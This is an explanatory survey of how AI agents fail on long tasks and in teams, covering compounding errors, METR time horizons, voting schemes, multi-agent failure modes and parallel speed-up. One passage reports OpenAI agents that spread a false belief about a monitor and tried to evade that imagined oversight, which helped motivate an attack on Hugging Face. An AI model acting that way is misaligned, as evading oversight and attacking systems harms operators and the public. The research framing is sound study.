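An agent working alone has no teammates to coordinate with, but its mistakes can still add up. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step is right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability

$$p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

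A small improvement per step therefore makes a large difference on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ succeeds half the time on tasks of about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps. That is 69 steps for an agent that gets 99% of them right and 693 for one that gets 99.9% right, though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

### Finding and repairing mistakes

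The formula assumes the chance of an error is the same on every task. Suppose instead that the agent makes no mistakes on half its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake, and changing this has a larger effect. Suppose a check finds a fraction $d$ of the wrong steps, and the agent redoes a step whenever the check rejects it. A step that passes is then right with probability

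$$p'=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)d}.$$

If $p$ is 0.99 and the check finds 90% of the mistakes, $p'$ is about 0.999, and the agent completes a 100-step task 90% of the time. It has to redo fewer than one step in a hundred. This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the agent can undo a wrong step, that the check never rejects a correct one, and that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. An agent can't undo some steps, such as sending an email, and a model that has misunderstood a step may misunderstand it again.

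The timing of the check also matters. If a test only examines the finished work, the agent needs about 23,000 full runs on average to get the 1,000-step task right. With a perfect check after every step, it needs about 1,010 steps in total.

### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into a known number of equal steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance. Both describe how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent takes.

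Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time. This is the $p^n$ argument with minutes in place of steps. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

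Setting $S(t)$ equal to a success rate $q$ gives the horizon for that rate:

$$\frac{T_q}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced these horizons, found that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Those ratios, about 0.17 to 0.25, are all below the predicted 0.32.

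Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, and the success rate on 27-minute tasks would be 94% rather than 80%.

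The longer horizon is very uncertain, and METR (2026) puts the lower end of its 95% range at 1 hour 49 minutes. Even with that value, the ratio would be only 0.25.

### What the mismatch suggests about tasks

The half-life model predicts a low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon if some tasks are riskier per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Each kind of task has a ratio of 0.32 on its own, but pooling the results gives a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The 80% horizon is short because the agent soon begins to fail the risky tasks, while the 50% horizon is much longer because the agent still completes most of the others.

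METR's data show differences of this kind. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of succeeding on each of these tasks, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of them.

Part of the mismatch may come from the way METR fits its curve. METR models the horizon for a success rate $q$ as

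$$T_q=T_{50}\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means that success falls more gradually as tasks get longer. This curve predicts almost perfect results on very short tasks, so a few failures there can flatten the whole curve. In an analysis of its own method, METR (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the new curve was steeper. The ratio rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2. Occasional failures on trivial tasks, which have little to do with errors building up, can therefore explain much of a low ratio.

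METR also found that a mistake in its fitting procedure had made all the curves slightly too flat until March 2026. It had published the Opus 4.5 figures before then. Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The larger task set it introduced in January included 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them (METR, 2026).

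*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its length. This changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten, according to the summary in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Horizons at higher success rates are even less certain. With the original Opus 4.5 figures, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Someone who needs an agent to be right 99% of the time would do better to test it repeatedly on the actual job than to calculate a figure from its 50% horizon.

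### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Hamilton (2026) suggested another explanation, that agents become less likely to fail the longer they have been working on a task. He fitted METR's results with

$$S(t)=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, this is Ord's model. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute is lower on longer tasks, as if an agent that survived the start were safer afterwards. Hamilton found a $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. He suggested that people are better at correcting their errors. The new curve fitted the data about as well as METR's.

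This convinced Ord, who withdrew his hypothesis of a constant risk in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he also wrote that Opus 4.5 puzzled him, because the gap between its horizons was large but its estimated $\kappa$ was similar to that of other models. An unusually low $\kappa$ would have explained the gap.

But the fitted curve can't show that the risk falls during any one task. In the example with two half-lives, the risk is constant within every task, but longer tasks seem safer per minute because the success rate on long tasks comes almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that METR's curve with a $\beta$ of at most 1 can always come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk. The same curve can also come from tasks on which the risk rises.

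Repeated runs give more evidence about whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk per minute is constant and the same for both tasks, two runs of a 30-minute task should both succeed as often as one run of an hour-long task. Similarly, four runs should all succeed half the time on tasks a quarter as long as the ordinary 50% horizon. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that this length was shorter than the ordinary horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. This suggests that the risk rises during a task, because a falling risk would make the factor larger than four.

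In Zhao's analysis of METR's runs, no model showed a clear fall in the risk of failure as tasks went on. For the five strongest models tested on the original set of tasks, the results pointed to a rising risk. On the newer set, this pattern disappeared for tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that separate runs are independent and that a longer task is like a shorter one continued, which METR's data can't confirm. An apparent rise in risk could mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than human times suggest. Still, Zhao's work removes the main reason for thinking that an agent is less likely to fail once it has got through the first hour. A direct test would run the same task at several lengths.

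### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The gap between pass@k and pass^k also depends on how much tasks differ. In *τ-bench*, a test in which agents handle customer requests under a company's rules, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight of eight attempts, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). If it had a 61% chance of completing each task, it would have succeeded all eight times on only about 2% of them ($0.61^8$). The 25% is a poor result for a customer service agent, but it also means that GPT-4o could do some of the tasks almost every time.

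If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials of a task, *τ-bench* (2024) estimates the chance that $k$ attempts would all succeed as

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the proportion of groups of $k$ trials that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 trials, for example, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so pass^3 is 36%. No group contains three failures, so pass@3 is 100%.

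*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The table gives the results for four models in percent.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Estimated chance of 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 11.8 |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of 20 successes, 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was second with 46.9%, although it ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%. Astra led GPT-5.2 by 12 points on single attempts, where GPT-5.2 scored 46.3%, and by 35 points on the estimated chance of 20 successes.

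The last column is somewhat too high because the estimate raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task that the agent completed 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a success. GPT-5.2 succeeded all 20 times on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured consistency by calculating, for each task with an observed success rate $\hat p$,

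$$(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

The result is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half of them succeed. The overall reliability score also includes how similar an agent's actions and costs are from run to run, how well it handles faults and changes in wording, and how well its stated confidence matches its results.

Princeton's *Key Findings* reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Gains were moderate on highly structured tasks and very small on open-ended ones. Most agents handled technical faults such as failed tool calls well, but some were sensitive to rewording, such as a customer asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

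Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. The formula may also contribute, because a model that always fails a task gets a perfect consistency score and would lose it by improving enough to succeed half the time. Two agents can also solve the same problem equally well with steps in a different order. The slow progress in overall reliability is therefore a reason to look at the separate measures, and doesn't by itself show that users get wrong results as often as before.

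*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analysis in several stages. On one group of its tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts at a task. The best agent, GPT-5.6-luna, did so on 11% of the tasks.

### When earlier errors cause later ones

An agent's past mistakes stay in its history and can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, called this self-conditioning. To separate it from poor planning, they gave models a simple task, repeatedly looking up numbers in a dictionary and adding them to a running total. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because of the errors in the history. Self-conditioning affected larger models too.

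Self-conditioning matters when the agent can still recover from an error. It doesn't change $p^n$, because under that formula the task fails at the first error. A coding agent that repairs a mistake may keep both the mistake and the repair in its history, so its later steps may be less reliable than assumed in the calculation with checks.

Sinha and colleagues found that asking a model to verify its own work didn't fully solve the problem and used up the context window faster. Majority voting helped Gemma3 12B, a small model from Google, only slightly. Showing it only the most recent turns helped much more, because it then saw fewer of its own errors. This worked because the only earlier information the model needed was the current total. In a software project, dropping older turns could remove the reason for an earlier design decision.

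Models that reason before they answer seem much less affected by self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) reports that Sinha and colleagues found that switching on the thinking mode of Qwen3 models removed the effect. The leading models of 2026 also reason before they answer, so the effect may be small or absent in them. But Serval's tests used the same Qwen3 models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether the same is true of the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

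Serval's experiment also shows that a model's history can harm its performance in other ways. Models processed a series of items while keeping a written count, which they read back and increased by one at each step. Inserting blocks of extra text harmed the count far more than the processing of individual items. An agent can therefore lose track of its progress and still process the current item correctly.

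### Voting on every step

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described MAKER, a system that prevents errors from building up by using several agents for each step. Suppose three agents each have a 99% chance of getting a step right and make their errors independently. The majority is right with probability

$$0.99^3+3(0.99)^2(0.01)=0.9997.$$

When three agents vote on each step, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% for a single agent to 97%. If the three instead work through all 100 steps separately and vote only on the final answer, at least two of them are right just 30% of the time. That is worse than using a single agent, and it takes as many steps as voting on each one. Voting helps only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which in this example is true of a single step but not of the whole task.

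MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Three voters at 99% would still get about 310 of these moves wrong. MAKER therefore lets agents keep voting on a step until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of the others. If the choice is between the right answer and one wrong answer, and each vote is right with probability $p$, the right one wins with probability

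$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If each voter is right 99% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a four-vote lead gives a 99% chance. A four-vote lead takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the agents nearly always agree. Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the number of votes needed per step rises slowly as a task gets longer. These figures are illustrative and aren't MAKER's measured error rates. MAKER also discards any answer with general signs of unreliability before it counts the votes.

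The method depends on keeping the steps small. Each agent in MAKER decides on a single move, so the system can compare the answers directly. *LEAD* (2026) tested a similar arrangement, without the voting, on this puzzle and another. The model received only the current position and returned one move and the resulting position. Errors in the history can't influence such a step, but if the new position is wrong, every later step builds on it.

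Voting also requires that the agents don't share their errors. If all three voters share one in ten of their mistakes, the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 97% to about 88%. More votes can't correct these shared mistakes, and a million-step task would almost certainly contain some. This may be why voting helped so little in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, if the voters all read a history containing the same earlier errors. MAKER's agents work on isolated steps, which removes that source of shared mistakes, but copies of one model can still misread the same position in the same way.

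The puzzle is an unusually favourable case because its rules define exactly what a step is and the current position contains everything an agent needs for the next one. The MAKER paper acknowledges that a short conventional program can also solve it, and notes that large real tasks may tolerate a few errors, which would make them easier than the puzzle. But an agent building a database or reviewing a contract first has to decide what the steps are, and if it leaves one out, voting on the others will not reveal the omission.

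## How teams of agents fail

Unlike the agents in MAKER, which vote on one move at a time, agents that share a larger task have to understand each other's work. This creates problems that an agent working alone can't have.

### Failures that take at least two agents

Information can get lost when one agent passes work to another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a run in which a supervisor agent directed a second agent that operated a phone app. The phone agent didn't tell the supervisor what kind of username the app required, and the supervisor didn't ask. They went back and forth until the task failed. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of handoff error. A message can leave out something the recipient needs, use a name that the recipient understands differently, contain wrong information, or go to an agent that can't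 do the job.

Agents can also make decisions that are sensible separately but don't work together. In a game from *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), each player picks a number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden total. The players can't communicate, and all get the same feedback. Suppose the total is 60 and three agents each pick 10. They learn that the sum is 30 too low. If each adds 30, the new sum is 120, which is 60 too high. When $n$ agents each correct the whole error, the next error is $n-1$ times as large and in the opposite direction. The agents would have reached 60 if all three had added 10. Groups of language models were more volatile in this game than groups of people.

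Duplicated work is easier to recognise. For example, two coding agents might read the same error report, find the same faulty line, and fix it in different ways. The team has then done the work twice and has to choose between the fixes. Cursor's planners duplicated work on a larger scale when they built three separate SQL packages. Best-of-N sampling also duplicates work, but the extra attempts are useful because a verifier picks the best one.

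Agents can also get stuck waiting for each other. One agent may wait to see the server's interface before writing the client, while the other waits to see the client before settling the interface. Neither has made a mistake, but no work gets done until one of them goes ahead or time runs out.

Finally, a group can agree on something false. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) recounts an example from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, drawing on the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. A few of OpenAI's agents concluded from a paper about their benchmark that the benchmark's scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify solutions that didn't use the intended weakness. No such check existed, but the claim spread over the agents' message board, and their effort to evade the imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack.

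A group can also lose a right answer that one member already has. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting question on which a minority of agents had the right answer but lost it after the agents criticised each other's estimates. On another question, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

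Sometimes no single agent has enough information to be right. Suppose three agents choose between two roads. All know that the northern road is shorter, and each knows of a different obstacle on it. If they discuss only what they all know, they will choose the northern road. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) tested groups on problems like this, which psychologists call hidden profiles. Cooperative agents tended to coordinate too much, but making them contradict each other more made it harder for the group to decide.

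### Fourteen failure modes

To find out how often such failures happen, Cemri and colleagues collected about 200 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source multi-agent systems, including ChatDev, which imitates a software company. Six of the systems, running on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, failed between 41% and 87% of their tasks on various benchmarks.

Annotators first read more than 150 traces and described the failures they found, without a prepared list. This took each of them over 20 hours. They grouped their notes into failure modes, and three annotators then labelled the same five traces separately. To measure how well they agreed, the study used Cohen's kappa,

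$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often annotators agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. The first result was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators rewrote, split and merged the definitions, and after three rounds they reached 0.88. OpenAI's model o1, which then took over the labelling, agreed with the human experts at 0.77.

The table gives each failure mode's share of all the failures labelled in the April 2025 version of the study. A run can contain several failures, so the shares aren't percentages of runs.

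| Category | Failure mode | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating a step | 17.1 |
| | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.0 |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.8 |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 3.3 |
| | Disobeying an assigned role | 0.5 |
| Between agents | Acting differently from its own reasoning | 14.0 |
| | Not asking for clarification | 11.7 |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.2 |
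| | Restarting the conversation | 2.3 |
| | Withholding information | 1.7 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2 |
| Checking | Stopping too early | 7.8 |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 6.8 |
| | Checking wrongly | 6.7 |

Most of these failures could also happen to a single agent. Only three modes clearly require a second agent (disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring input), and together they account for 2.3% of failures. Not asking for clarification adds another 11.7% if the question would have gone to another agent. Teamwork may have caused some of the other failures. For example, an agent may repeat a step because it doesn't know that a teammate has already done it. But the study labelled only teams, so we can't tell from its percentages how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

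Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a change to the team's structure raised it by 15.6, but ChatDev still failed more than half of its tasks. They suspect that better models won't be enough, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly designed. Their results are not a test of this, because the models they used are more than two years old. The public dataset, *MAD*, has since grown to 1,642 traces from five models.

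A follow-up, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026), studies agents that act for different people and keep some information private. It matches the failure modes it finds with the 14 above. Some are the same, such as when an agent delegates a job and then doesn't use the result. Others are more severe in this setting, such as when a lead agent doesn't ask questions. A few are not on the earlier list, such as when an agent never discovers that another agent has the ability it needs.

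### Identical agents that speak in turn

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a discussion gets better as more copies of one model join it. One to eight agents took turns answering a question for three rounds, each reading everything said so far. The first agent then wrote the final answer.

The amount of reading grows quickly. If $n$ agents speak for $T$ rounds, the agents read

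$$\frac{nT(nT+1)}{2}$$

earlier messages in total, including those read for the final answer. Over three rounds, that is 21 messages for two agents and 300 for eight, so four times as many agents read about 14 times as much.

With small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding agents lowered accuracy. With models of about 70 billion, it often raised accuracy at first and then lowered it. On logical reasoning, eight Llama-3.1-70B agents scored 27 points lower than one. A question about Aristotle and people who knowingly do wrong shows how adding agents can hurt accuracy. With two or three agents, one that had the right answer led the discussion. With four or five, the agents exchanged apologies and praise, and some confused the concept with self-control. With eight, so many agents repeated the right answer that the group chose it again.

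Li and colleagues attribute the decline to coordination overhead, meaning redundant messages and conflicting lines of reasoning. To check whether models were simply handling long texts badly, they added neutral filler to the shorter discussions so that groups of every size read the same amount. Qwen2.5-72B still scored 60.8% in algebra with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight, so length alone can't explain the pattern.

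Filler is probably easier to ignore than a teammate's plausible but wrong argument, so the test doesn't rule out that models handle long, relevant discussions badly. The sample is also small, with 17 questions per subject, each asked three times, so the drop from four agents to eight is a difference of four answers out of 51. Scores also peaked and then declined in a second kind of discussion, with a fully connected group and flexible speaking order. Its algebra score fell from 75% to 50% when a sixth agent joined, which seems too abrupt to come from a gradual build-up of overhead.

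### Groups that split into camps

In the Flag Game, which Pavlova and Tanaka developed at NTT Research and Harvard University, agents have to identify a hidden flag from a list of 28 countries. Each agent sees one sixteenth of the flag. In the main version, one agent at a time tells another which country it suspects and why. France's flag has blue, white and red stripes and Peru's has red, white and red, so an agent that sees only white and red can't rule out Peru.

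The average share of GPT-4o agents that ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in each way, with ranges because consensus and a split can be defined differently. A few games ended with no clear camps.

| Agents | Agreed on the right country | Agreed on a wrong country | Split into camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.0–52.6 | 26.3–34.2 | 13.2–23.7 |
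| 8 | 47.4 | 5.3–23.7 | 26.3–44.7 |
| 16 | 50.0–52.6 | 0.0–10.5 | 18.4–44.7 |
| 32 | 42.1–47.4 | 0.0 | 31.6–55.3 |
| 64 | 36.8–42.1 | 0.0–5.3 | 34.2–55.3 |
| 128 | 37.8–40.5 | 0.0 | 56.8–59.5 |

Groups of 16 agents agreed on the right country about as often as groups of four, but agreed on a wrong one much less often. Larger groups more often split between the right country and a similar-looking one.

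Pavlova and Tanaka explain this with a simple model. An agent has a probability $a_T$ of seeing a part of the flag that convinces it of the right country, and a probability $a_R$ of seeing one that convinces it of the rival. Agents that see neither copy what they hear. In a group of $N$ agents, the chance that nobody is convinced of the right country is $(1-a_T)^N$, and the chance that nobody is convinced of the rival is $(1-a_R)^N$.

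In one chart, each agent has about a 29% chance of being convinced of the right country and a 16% chance of being convinced of the rival. A quarter of groups of four then have no agent convinced of the right country, so nobody can reliably stop the group from drifting to a wrong one. Only 0.4% of groups of 16 lack an agent convinced of the right country, but 94% have at least one convinced of the rival. Agents convinced of different countries can't convert each other. If five agents are convinced of the right country and three of the rival, and the others copy both equally readily, on average 62.5% of the group ends up right.

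This explains the camps better than it explains the peak. With fixed probabilities and unbiased copying, average accuracy never falls as the group grows. The calculation produces a peak only when it uses the evidence measured in each game, and that peak is at 32 agents. The experiment had only about 40 games per group size, so the peak's location is uncertain anyway. NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* presents the result as evidence that multi-agent systems have an optimal operating range, but the figure of 16 comes from one model in one game. Wang and colleagues' single teams did not decline until they had somewhere between 64 and 100 agents.

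A split among agents may also be less harmful than the lower accuracy suggests. Pavlova and Tanaka point out that a divided group still contains the right answer, while a group that agrees on a wrong answer has no agent left to correct it. Users who see the disagreement also have a reason to check the answer.

Group size can change which option a group prefers when the task stays the same. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied groups of identical agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. According to NERDS, one author's research group, the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one, or lead the group to choose the opposite of what each agent would choose alone.

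### An anecdote from Minecraft

Y Combinator Labs and the start-up Olam Labs put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and asked them to build a thriving civilisation. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that an agent called Ada was listed first in the directory, and 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to it. Ada became the leader without any discussion.

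Monsters killed agents 22 times during the first night. After the third night, according to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, Ada suspended distant digging and exploration and told agents to wait in lit shelters for safe tasks. This protected them but made food harder to get. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. After one agent ate a chicken that Ada had thrown to another, agents introduced labelled chests for rations and sent 85 warnings about throwing things.

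The researchers said that what they saw in a Minecraft run with 50 agents resembled their experience with coding agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*. But they ran it only once, with one model, and didn't test a smaller group for comparison, so the run can't show that 50 agents were too many.

### Remedies and what they cost

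Shared records of decisions should help prevent agents from making incompatible choices. Cursor's new system used such records and had far fewer merge conflicts than the old one, but Cursor hasn't reported how much the records contributed to the drop. It also hasn't published how many tokens the agents use to read and update them.

The evidence for acceptance checks is better. Without its reviews, AutoSwarm lost nearly all its advantage over a single agent on the Minecraft crafting problems, though part of the reviews' benefit may come from the extra computation they use. Checks can also slow a team down. Samway and colleagues' coding teams scored higher when the lead agent collected every worker's report, but they took more than twice as long.

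AutoSwarm doesn't show what an independent reviewer would add, because its reviewer is usually the agent that assigned the work. In one version of the Flag Game, an outside manager read reports from eight observer agents but never saw the flag. With the same observers, the manager named the right country 57% of the time when it was GPT-5.4 and about 48% when it was GPT-4o. Adding an outsider takes only one more agent, but that agent needs to be good at judging reports.

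Smaller groups don't necessarily require a smaller budget, because a developer can divide the same agents into several separate teams, as Wang and colleagues did. But a discovery then stays within its team, and the developer needs a verifier to pick the best team's result.

The easiest remedy with a measured effect is to add a sentence to the prompt. When all eight agents in the Flag Game could see each other's guesses, instructions to give those guesses more weight raised the average share of right answers from 54% to 81%. In the version where agents talked in pairs, they did best when told to give others' messages somewhat more weight than their own evidence. Telling them to rely on others' messages even more lowered accuracy, because a listener hears only one speaker at a time and that speaker may be wrong.

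## How much time many agents save

Suppose one agent finishes a task in 100 hours and a team of ten agents finishes it equally well in 20. The team is five times as fast but uses 200 agent-hours instead of 100. This comparison works only if the single agent can finish the task. If a team gets a result that one agent would never reach, calling the team "faster" understates what it did.

OpenAI describes ultra, the multi-agent setting of its GPT-5.6 models, as both its highest-capability setting and a way to finish complex tasks faster. Most of the evidence supports the claim about speed, but the time saved grows much more slowly than the number of agents.

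### Amdahl's law

Some work has to happen in order. An agent can't test a program before another has written it, and workers can't start on a plan that doesn't exist yet. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on speed. If $N$ agents can share a fraction $f$ of the work perfectly and one agent has to do the rest, the team is faster than a single agent by a factor of

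$$S(N)=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/N}.$$

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 95 hours of that work can be done in parallel. Ten agents need 5 hours for the sequential part and 9.5 for the rest, so they are about 7 times as fast as one. A hundred agents need 5.95 hours in total, which is about 17 times as fast. Adding more agents can save less than another hour, because the sequential part still takes 5 hours, so no team can be more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

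The sequential part may also be a person's work. Liang (2026) models a task as many small decisions, some of which a person has to make because nothing the agents have learned covers them. As long as these are a fixed share of all decisions, human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the effort, but it still grows in proportion to the task unless no decision is new. The model is simplified and not based on measurements, but it describes a familiar situation in which many agents wait for one person to answer a question.

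An idle agent costs less than an idle employee because it writes no tokens. Under Amdahl's law, the total work stays fixed, at 100 hours in the example. Real teams do extra work because they exchange messages and sometimes do the same thing twice.

### The power rule

Economists who study research have a simpler rule that allows for this. $N$ agents work $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one, where λ, the parallelisation exponent, is usually between 0 and 1. If one agent needs $T_1$ hours, then

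$$T_N=\frac{T_1}{N^\lambda},\qquad N\,T_N=N^{1-\lambda}\,T_1.$$

The second formula gives the total agent-hours. With λ at 0.5, 100 agents are 10 times as fast as one agent and use 10 times the agent-hours. With λ at 0.7, they are about 25 times as fast and use about 4 times the agent-hours. The table compares the speed-ups that the two rules predict.

| Agents | Amdahl's law, 95% parallel | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
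|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 32 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 631 |

At 100 agents, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up between those of the two power rules, so an experiment of that size might not show which rule is right. But a power rule that matched Amdahl's 16.8 at 100 agents would give a speed-up of about 280 at 10,000 agents, where Amdahl's law gives less than 20.

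λ can fall below 1 even when agents never get in each other's way, although economists call it the "stepping on toes" parameter. Suppose an attempt takes an hour and succeeds 5% of the time. One agent that keeps trying needs 20 hours on average. Twenty agents that each start a new attempt every hour need about 1.6 hours, which makes them about 13 times as fast and gives a λ of 0.85. A hundred agents nearly always succeed in the first hour but can't finish sooner, so they are only about 20 times as fast as one agent, and λ drops to 0.65. A single value of λ is therefore only an approximation over a limited range of team sizes.

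### Ord's estimate

Ord, who proposed the half-life model described earlier, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, according to Understanding AI. He considers this close to economists' estimates for teams of people. For large teams, the estimated time savings vary widely within this range. An 88-hour run with 10,000 agents, such as OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, would have taken one agent about a year if λ is 0.5 and more than six years if it is 0.7.

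How far the estimate applies to other work depends on how similar that work is to the tasks behind it, because λ describes the task and the harness as well as the model. Two measured times are enough to calculate a value:

$$\lambda=\frac{\ln(T_1/T_N)}{\ln N}.$$

In Ilin and Richtárik's robot-routing experiment, six agents finished about twice as fast as one, which gives a λ of about 0.39. Samway and colleagues' coding teams took longer than a single agent, so their λ would be negative. But those teams also scored higher, and the formula is meaningful only when the team and the single agent reach the same result.

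λ may also rise as companies get better at training agents to cooperate, according to Understanding AI, and it may already be higher for long tasks on which agents can check their progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide, coordinate and combine work as a technology of its own, with teams of agents as an example. In that account, a project can use only as much research effort as is available or as this technology allows, whichever is less. When the technology is the limit, extra agents add nothing until someone finds a better way to organise them, after which they may suddenly become useful. A smooth curve with a fixed λ would not capture either effect.

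### When smaller teams catch up

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results for teams of different sizes. Most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. According to Understanding AI, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 and 30 after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

The later results suggest that 100 agents scored higher than 10 at two hours mostly because they were faster, rather than because they could solve problems that 10 can't. If λ is 0.5, ten agents should need about 6.3 hours to reach the score that 100 agents reach in two, and 30 agents should need about 3.7. If λ is 0.7, the times are about 10 and 4.6 hours. Comparing such predictions with the times teams actually take to reach the same score would be a simple test of the power rule.

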